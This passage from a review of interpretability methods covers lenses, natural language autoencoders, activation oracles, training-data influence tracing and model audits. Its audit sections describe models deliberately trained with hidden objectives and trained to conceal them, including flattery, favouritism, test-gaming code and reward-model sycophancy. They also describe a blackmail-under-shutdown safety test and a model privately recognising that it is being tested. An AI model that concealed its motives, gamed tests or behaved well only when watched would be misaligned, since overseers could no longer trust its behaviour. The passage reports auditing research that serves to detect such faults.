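Each term is the average score difference between right and wrong answers, and the baseline is the model with every connection patched. If the full model has a difference of 4, the baseline 0 and the circuit 3, the faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit has a larger difference than the full model. Circuits small enough to interpret may have low faithfulness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2025 study of SAE features in which the circuits the researchers interpreted reached a faithfulness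 of only 0.21.

A circuit can score high even when the model uses more than one method. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions such as which object is in box D. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the addition problems and 0.70 on the box questions. But the search had combined two circuits, since the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions and the circuit for box questions alone scored 0.12 on the addition problems.

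To see whether this can happen within one task, they wrote 32 versions of four tasks and tested 136 pairs of versions across three models. They counted a circuit as failing on another version if it did worse than that version's own circuit by more than chance variation among the test prompts would explain. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's version. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

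Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence worked on every version in all three models. Rewording an addition also made little difference in Llama, the only model tested on it. Circuits found on "10 + 50 =" and on "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" scored at least 0.90 on each other's prompts. For the sentences about giving, when the names were reversed or the sentence was made passive, at least one of the two versions' circuits still worked on the other version. Often the circuit for a harder version also worked on the easier one, but not the reverse. In Llama, the circuit for sentences with three people scored 0.98 on sentences with two, while the two-person circuit scored 0.57 on sentences with three.

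The table lists the seven pairs in which both circuits failed. The figures in brackets are the scores of the circuit found on the version being tested:

| Model | Version A | Version B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | names | "Person X", "Person Y" | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | names | "Person X", "Person Y" | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
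| Qwen2.5 7B | names | "Person X", "Person Y" | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | three people | two people and an extra sentence | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | third of eight boxes | eighth box | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | fourth of eight boxes | eighth box | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | first of eight boxes | eighth box | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |

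Replacing names with letters made both circuits fail in every model. Moving to another domain isn't always so harmful. In Llama, at least one circuit still worked after the boxes changed from lettered to coloured.

Rai and colleagues regard these seven pairs as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task, though some pairs are stronger evidence than others. Qwen's circuit for the eighth box still reaches 0.92 on the fourth, which hardly suggests a separate mechanism. The allowance for chance also covers only the test prompts, not the prompts used to find the circuit. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same version had an overlap of only 0.58, where 1 means identical connections. The overlap for the seven pairs was 0.30 to 0.48, so part of the difference may be noise in the search.

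The proposed remedy is to group the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. The grouping largely separated the two versions in all seven pairs. For the other pairs, the circuits found this way did not consistently reveal more structure than circuits from random groups.

### Parts that every task needs

A circuit can also work on many prompts because almost every task depends on the same parts. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They measured how much of a typical prompt's circuit consists of parts that recur in at least half the prompts for that task. They also removed each circuit and compared the damage to its own task with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits:

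| Circuits made of | Recurring parts | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large parts were stable, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but changed from prompt to prompt, and circuits of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B were much the same. This variation isn't necessarily an error, because a model that adds numbers with features for particular digits, as Haiku does, should activate different neurons for 36 + 59 and 21 + 32.

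The circuit found also depends on the method. Two ways of estimating the effects produced circuits made of large parts for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 on average, compared with 0.56 for the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks. A researcher who reports that two tasks share a circuit therefore needs to compare them with an unrelated task and repeat the search with another method.

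The Dallas experiments are good evidence that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step on that prompt, because replacing Texas with California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. To claim that Haiku generally answers two-step questions this way, a researcher would have to repeat the swap with other wordings and subjects, such as companies and their founders, and check that unrelated answers stay the same. Even if no intermediate step appears in another graph, the model may have used one that the transcoder has no feature for.

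## Translation studies: turning activations into readable text

Researchers needed a trained transcoder, a graph for the prompt and people to interpret its features to find "Texas" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. With a static word vector, they can list the nearest words. For example, GloVe's neighbours of "frog" give a reader a good idea of what the vector represents. Translation methods try to make activations similarly readable, and their output has grown from single words to several paragraphs.

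### Skipping the remaining layers

The logit lens, which a blogger proposed in 2020, treats an activation from the middle of a model as if it came from the last layer. For the activation h after some layer, it computes

logit lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm(h) )

W_U is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling the model normally applies just before unembedding. Each token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the rescaled activation. The logit lens is therefore a nearest-neighbour search in the unembedding table, with the dot product in place of cosine similarity. Merullo and colleagues used the logit lens on GPT-2 Medium and saw "Poland" change to "Warsaw" at layer 19.

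The logit lens can work because layers only add to the residual stream, so late activations are already close to the form that the unembedding decodes. But an early layer may store a concept along a different direction from the concept's unembedding vector. Suppose "Mars" has the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "red" has (0, 1). An early layer might represent Mars as (0, 1), which later layers turn into (1, 0). The logit lens would then give "red" at that early layer, although the model is representing Mars.

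Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call this representational drift. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 layers, they found the logit lens's output uninterpretable before layer 21. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites findings that the logit lens fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT and that its readings favour some tokens over others.

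Belrose and colleagues' correction, the tuned lens, first passes the activation through a learned matrix A and vector b:

tuned lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm(A h + b) )

The tuned lens transforms each layer's activations with a separate matrix A and vector b, which are trained so that the decoded result matches the model's final prediction. The model itself is left unchanged. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens did, and it gave interpretable results in GPT-Neo's earlier layers.

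In the example, A could swap the two numbers, so that the lens would correctly give "Mars". But if the model is going to answer "red", the training rewards a lens that gives "red" straight away. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a prompt that the model completes with "red" after identifying Mars, and compared both lenses with a new one, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. The table shows the top word at each depth, where 100 percent is the last layer:

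| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 38 to 58% | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
| Above about 58% | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |

In the first third of the model, none of the lenses gave meaningful readings. The tuned lens still predicted the output best there, but almost all of its advantage came from b, which is the same for every activation and so reflects only what text usually contains.

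### The J-lens

Anthropic published the J-lens in July 2026. It relies on cause and effect instead of a trained prediction. If someone slightly changes one number in an activation, the later layers pass the change on, and every number in the final activation shifts a little. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these shifts, each divided by the size of the change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

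J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm(J h) )

Each layer has its own J. In the Mars example, J is the matrix that swaps the two numbers, so the lens gives "Mars". If J is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

They average over many texts because the Jacobian for a single text also depends on how the concept is used in that text. Including later positions also helps, as Neel Nanda explains in an invited review. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" long before the word is needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token, so a method based only on the next token can easily miss it.

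Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, also explains why a Jacobian should work better than the tuned lens. When an activation represents basketball, for example, a tuned lens learns to predict the model's usual final output, including everything the later layers add. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change to the activation, which is too small to trigger that further processing. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) makes the comparison more precise by relating the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout and working out how the two differ when activations aren't normally distributed or the later layers respond nonlinearly.

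The J-lens also gives every token a direction at each layer, its row in the product W_U J, so researchers can test a reading by changing the activation along that direction. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", applying the J-lens to the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 gave "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

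In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests a real intermediate step. If the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

### Words the model doesn't use, and numbers the lens doesn't show

A word can appear in the readout without being involved in the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, and the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often whatever they asked the model to do. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations, it called the passage French and, asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

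The lens can also miss information that the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with line breaks at the right column, which requires some record of line length, but the lens showed no numbers while the model did this. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping them changed the answer.

The J-lens directions that are active at any one time account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses the parallels and differences.

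### Replications

Nanda and two co-workers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts. They reproduced several results, including those on multilingual prompts, but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because they made mistakes or because the model was weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a direction for capitals, as in word2vec, changing "France" can change the answer even if the model never uses France as a separate step.

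Nanda was nevertheless persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly read. The review recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and warns that it will probably miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports that the logit lens recovered the next token better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worst at this task, but they see that as an advantage because they want to find steps the model doesn't state, not predict its output. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to dismiss because the J-lens formula includes later positions. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and neither test looked for intermediate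 concepts.

On a larger model, Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counted the prompts on which each lens detected a word that the model suppressed. The J-lens detected the word on slightly more prompts than the logit lens at every depth, for example 25 against 21 in the later middle layers. Because the difference is small and the logit lens needs no preparation, it remains a reasonable first choice for late layers.

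All three lenses can label only concepts that have their own token. In Claude, "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group found that one that means "what does it mean" appeared in readouts of puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. An English readout could not have shown this because an English vocabulary has no such token.

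### Descriptions that another model can turn back into numbers

Lists of words also leave out how the concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe one spider with eight legs or eight spiders. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that writes several short paragraphs instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder, except that a text takes the place of the list of features:

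1. Take an activation h from a chosen layer of the target model and rescale it to length 1.
2. Insert it into the prompt of a second model, the verbalizer, where a token's input vector would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the description, and nothing else, to a third model, the reconstructor, which turns it into a vector ĥ.
4. Calculate the error |h − ĥ|². Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that lead to small errors.

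The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor has only the layers up to the chosen one. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. So the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. During reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting too far keeps the descriptions readable.

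They measured success as the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share is 0.7. Training on the summaries gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

If the J-lens directions account for at most 10 percent of the variance, an NLA could reach 0.8 on this score without describing any of the intermediate steps that the J-lens finds. The score measures how much of the vector the text captures, but the text may miss the part that most affects the model's output.

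### Five tests on three Claude models

The training does not reward true statements, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions included information they expected the activations to contain. They ran five tests on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three models. For example, they could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it.

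Some of the improvements were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent, so the initial training on summaries accounts for most of that score. This NLA also did best on four of the five tests although it explained the smallest share of variance, so that share is a poor guide for comparing models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so although the scores improved with training, they aren't evidence that these tasks require an NLA.

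The verbalizer and reconstructor might also have learned a private code that carries information in the choice or order of words. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

They also report several failures:

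- The descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA said that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a historical source that didn't appear in it.
- The writing gets worse as training goes on.
- The method is expensive. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Describing every token becomes impractical for texts of more than about 10,000 tokens.
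- A description can't show which part of the activation led to a given claim, or how the model computed anything.

The descriptions' claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than their claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes when they read the descriptions, including when auditing new models.

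### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA describes whatever helps rebuild the vector, which may not be what a researcher wants to know. Researchers can instead use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" They can create training examples with known answers by putting the answer in the context. For instance, they tell a model to bring quantum mechanics into its next response, record activations from the conversation, and train the oracle to identify what the assistant is doing.

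Karvonen and colleagues coined the name "activation oracle" in 2025, building on earlier work by Pan and colleagues. They found that oracles answer better if they first learn a simpler task, such as reconstructing text from an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried starting from an NLA's verbalizer instead. This worked better than no preparation, but a model that had learned to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation was often about as good and took less compute to train.

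Rephrasing a question could change their oracles' scores by 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers. In a test involving a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle's output said that users choose the phrase "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which was irrelevant. Training the oracles on data from a single narrow set of questions probably made both problems worse.

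### Reading or guessing?

The most serious objection to all such descriptions is that the verbalizer, the model that writes them, may add information that isn't in the activation. Suppose an activation encodes only that the text mentions Dallas. The verbalizer has learned in training that Dallas is in Texas, so it may write that the target model is thinking about Texas. That description would be fluent and plausible, and it would match what circuit tracing found in Haiku, but it would come from the verbalizer's own training, whether or not the target model had used the same fact.

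A linear probe is much less able to make such inferences, since it only computes weighted sums. The verbalizer, by contrast, is a copy of the target model with nearly all of its knowledge. Its initial training may also encourage guessing, because the prompt for the summaries asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text. An oracle also receives a question, which can suggest an answer. If someone asks whether the model believes the user is Russian, "yes" may seem likely whatever the activation contains.

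Checking a description against the text can easily verify that the passage is about Korean history, for example, but it is harder to verify claims about how the model interpreted the passage. Even very implausible descriptions are hard to rule out. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of an NLA that describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs. This description is unlikely to reflect the model's computation, but it could, so the researchers avoid calling it false.

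One control compares an oracle with the same model before oracle training, much as random labels provide a baseline for a probe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied this control using a model that outputs a marker in some responses, so the right answer is known. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. On a set of chat conversations, the oracle scored 0.562 at predicting the marker and the untrained version scored 0.431, so the training helped, but the oracle was still only slightly better than chance. A J-lens readout scored 0.821 on the same conversations, so the activations contained far more information about the marker than the oracle's answers did. On another benchmark, the J-lens was also near chance, at 0.516.

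Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from NLA descriptions. Reconstructions were worse after deleting true claims than after deleting false ones, as expected if the true claims reflect the activation. The difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true, and the test covered only claims about the text.

They also edited descriptions and measured the effect on the model. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference as a steering vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit contained no numbers to copy,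 so this is better evidence than an earlier experiment in which they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" to alter a rhyme. But the model's preference for even numbers was fragile and didn't appear in the public version.

This experiment tests the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. The steering vector depends only on the two texts, so it would have been the same if the verbalizer had guessed the first text. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a direction that affects the model, but not that the verbalizer got those words from the activation.

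A more direct control is to change the activation and check whether the description changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that adding a vector associated with being tested made the descriptions mention tests more often, and subtracting it made them mention tests less often. But the steered model also wrote different responses, so the text had changed along with the activations. The Dallas prompt would allow a cleaner test, because researchers can swap "Texas" for "California" in the activation without changing the text. The verbalizer's description should then mention California if it is based on the swapped activation, but Texas if it is inferred from "Dallas".

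## Audits: models with planted faults and models in use

An auditor has to find out whether a model has a fault, what the fault is and, if possible, where it came from, usually without a known answer to check. A program can search a table of word vectors for faults and trace one back to particular training documents. But nobody can list every text a language model might receive, and many auditors have neither its weights nor its training data.

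### A program that writes its own association tests

A WEAT finds only the associations that someone thought of testing. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, wrote a program that composes the tests itself from a table of word vectors and a list of first names:

1. Remove names with other common uses, such as "May" and "Virginia", and cluster the vectors of the rest into 12 groups.
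2. Cluster the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food, jobs and sports.
3. In each category, assign every word to the closest group of names, and keep the three words most strongly associated with each group.
4. Rotate all the word vectors at random while leaving the names in place, and repeat the selection. Do this 10,000 times and count how often the association is at least as strong as the real one.

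The rotation destroys only the relation between words and names. The program has to repeat the selection each time because the best three words out of hundreds will look associated with a group by chance alone.

The groups of names turned out to differ in race, age and gender, although the program had no information about any of these. One group consisted mostly of Israeli names, which an American auditor might not have thought of testing. To check the associations, Swinger and colleagues asked crowd workers which group of names society would stereotypically link with each set of three words. The workers chose among eight groups on average:

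| Table | Significant associations | Crowd chose the same group | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

(The percentages cover only the 12 highest-ranked tests for each table.)

In word2vec, "hostess" and "volleyball" were associated with a group of names that is 98 percent female, and "cab driver" and "cornerback" with one that is 95 percent male. "Hostess" is also closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", so a program that compares job applicants could pick up gender from a college sport even with the names deleted. Swinger and colleagues found the same kind of indirect link in 99 percent of the 2,713 combinations they checked in word2vec.

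The scan can miss groups and associations that its lists leave out. For example, it found no Asian American group when run on first names, but it did when run on surnames. The default settings also leave out most of word2vec's 3 million entries, though an auditor can add more and run the program again. A scan that finds few associations is weaker evidence than one that finds many. After Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from an embedding table, the scan found far fewer associations for the most gendered groups of names, but Gonen and Goldberg could still recover the gender association of most words from that table.

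### Which articles make the vectors biased

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced the bias in GloVe vectors to individual documents. They defined a document's contribution as the WEAT effect size with the document in the training text minus the effect size without it. Retraining GloVe once for every newspaper article would take far too long, so they estimated the new vectors with influence functions, a method from statistics:

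new w_i ≈ w_i − H_i⁻¹ (g̃_i − g_i)

Here w_i is the vector of word i, and g_i is the gradient of the training loss with respect to that vector. g̃_i is the same gradient after subtracting the article's co-occurrence counts, and H_i (the Hessian) measures how sharply the loss curves. If a vector had only one number, and removing an article changed the gradient from 0 to 0.2 where the curvature is 2, the number would fall by 0.1. Brunet and colleagues treated each word's second vector, which represents it as a neighbour, as fixed, so they could update each word separately and only had to update the few words in the test.

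They checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining. The estimates explained at least 98.5 percent of the variance in the actual changes. They couldn't check single articles this way because the effect of one article is smaller than the random differences between two training runs.

In word embeddings trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles, male words were closer to science words and female words to arts words, with an effect size of 1.14. Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07 percent of the total, reversed the association. Many of the articles that strengthened it were about the work of male scientists and engineers, and some of these were obituaries. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" was among the articles that weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, so a search for those words would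 have missed them.

When Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, the bias in word2vec also fell, from an effect size of 1.35 to 0.11.

This success is partly due to a weakness of the WEAT. Many of the influential articles contain "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's vector depends on few sentences, so a few articles can move it and change the average. Someone could use this to make a biased table pass the test.

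### Tracing a language model's output

The same method applies to a language model, at least in principle. The influence of a training example z on an output q is

influence(z, q) = g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

where g_q and g_z are the gradients of the model's loss on the output and on the example. These gradients now cover all the model's parameters. With 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers compress the gradients and approximate H. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a language model.

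Such calculations can now cover large training sets. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) introduced TrackStar, a method that searched more than 160 billion tokens for the examples that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model, without narrowing the search beforehand. But language models seldom have an equivalent of the 1,000 newspaper articles. Anthropic had earlier found that a small fraction of the training data accounts for most of the influence on an output, but that each passage has only a tiny influence. Matlin et al. (2026) found the scores for single documents too noisy to show which parts of the training data support which abilities in OLMo3-7B, so they pooled the scores into 576 combinations of format and topic.

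In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether high scores identify the right examples, using models small enough to retrain. To study a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, they removed the sentences that mention both places and trained a second model on the rest. For the questions that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set. They did the same for four grammatical patterns.

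The best result was 86 percent, for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"), the result was only 30 percent, while a keyword search reached 100 percent. For facts, the influence methods reached 35 percent on one set of training texts and 26 percent on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two places or people involved. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

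Such sentences aren't necessarily errors, because frequent mentions of Paris may well make "Paris" a likelier answer. Removing the sentences that supported a fact also had little effect overall. On facts with at least ten supporting sentences, the Wikipedia model's accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influential examples are mostly relevant but often don't contain the fact or pattern itself. They also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

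Tracing has worked better on fine-tuning data, where the datasets are small enough for researchers to check the results by retraining the model. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, for example, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics too. *Concept Influence* (2026) scores each example by its effect on a concept inside the model, such as "evil". Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model more "evil" than training on the full set. A simpler method, which measures how far examples lie along a concept vector, was competitive when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, but on school mathematics problems it sometimes missed the harmful examples entirely.

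*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found examples that raised or lowered the rate of bad behaviour, but the researchers couldn't work out what made them influential. Wrong and assertive advice tended to have higher influence scores, yet filtering by those two qualities worked less well than filtering by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models, so an auditor has to repeat the calculation for each model.

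Text matching covers far more data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds. Its index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match for a phrase, the program looks up where the phrase would belong in the index and checks the entries on either side. It then keeps the longest and most unusual matches and displays the documents that contain them. For example, a user who sees a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle can open the web page where the same words appeared and judge whether the page is reliable.

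Liu and colleagues point out that an exact match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model might have produced the same words without that document, and a search for exact matches will miss a paraphrase that had more influence. Both kinds of tracing also require the full training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes this data for its OLMo models, but the training data of many other models is secret.

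### Games with a known answer

If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, the model may have no serious fault or the auditor may have missed one. Researchers therefore train a fault into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a motive that explains many of a model's odd habits. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a program that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model to give answers it had learned would score highly with reward models, even when those answers don't help the user. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as including chocolate in recipes and not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model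 to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal the reason. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the hidden objective.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or favouring Russia's interests. Each behaviour has four versions because the researchers varied two parts of the training. They planted the behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess by having it imitate evasive answers, and for half of the models they also penalized confessions.

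The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one further tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each figure below is the success rate over all 56 models, with 16 runs per model:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
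| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words are fixed, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's behaviour. They work partly because they take the model out of its assistant role. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's next message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs. None of the tools that examine the model's internals helped the agent find this favouritism.

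There were five internal tools: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two steering vectors. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confessing | Average change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | imitation | +6.7 points |
| Documents | imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
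| Conversations | imitation | about 1 point |
| Conversations | imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

The internal tools can be useful. On a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But two of the behavioural tools with helpers reached 15.

Tools can also make an agent perform worse by distracting it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. In another case, the model's fault was writing programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder correctly showed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to make better use of what tools reveal as the agents improve, so the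 low scores partly reflect the agent they used.

The success rates might be lower in a real audit. The benchmark allows ten guesses, which is generous because an auditor would have to check all of them and most would be false. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed the tools on 12 models with the weaker training against confessing, which may be one reason the tools did better on models of that type.

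Outside auditors don't need a model's activations to use the best tools, but they need control over the prompt's format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

### Reading a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model with the Oxford study to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into written descriptions. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, rather than just list them.

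According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, received one that included chocolate, and read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these described the chocolate as an example of known biases in reward models.

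This is an advance because earlier agents depended on the training data. Bricken and colleagues found in 2025 that a sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training texts included the invented documents. The NLA's training texts didn't include them. But the NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, so its descriptions may draw on what that model learned from the documents as well as on the activation. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to learn about the motive, though it makes the descriptions weaker evidence of what the model was computing at that moment.

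The researchers also had an advantage a real auditor would lack. They trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for biases in reward models. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit to evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, then applied them to every run. The change seems reasonable, but it favours methods that read activations.

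Access to the right data was at least as useful as an NLA. Agents that could search only the texts from the model's first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. An NLA gave them no further benefit. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they looked mainly in the data from later stages.

### Signs that a model treats a test as a test

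Anthropic used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. One of its safety tests checks whether the model will resort to blackmail in a fictional company where it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, the model didn't blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

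If a model behaves well only because it treats the situation as a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore measured how common signs of this are. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and had another model check whether the description of any of these tokens referred to a test. They also graded 186 descriptions themselves and agreed with the model on 97 percent of them.

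Nobody can observe directly whether the model treats a situation as a test, so they checked whether the measure changed when it should:

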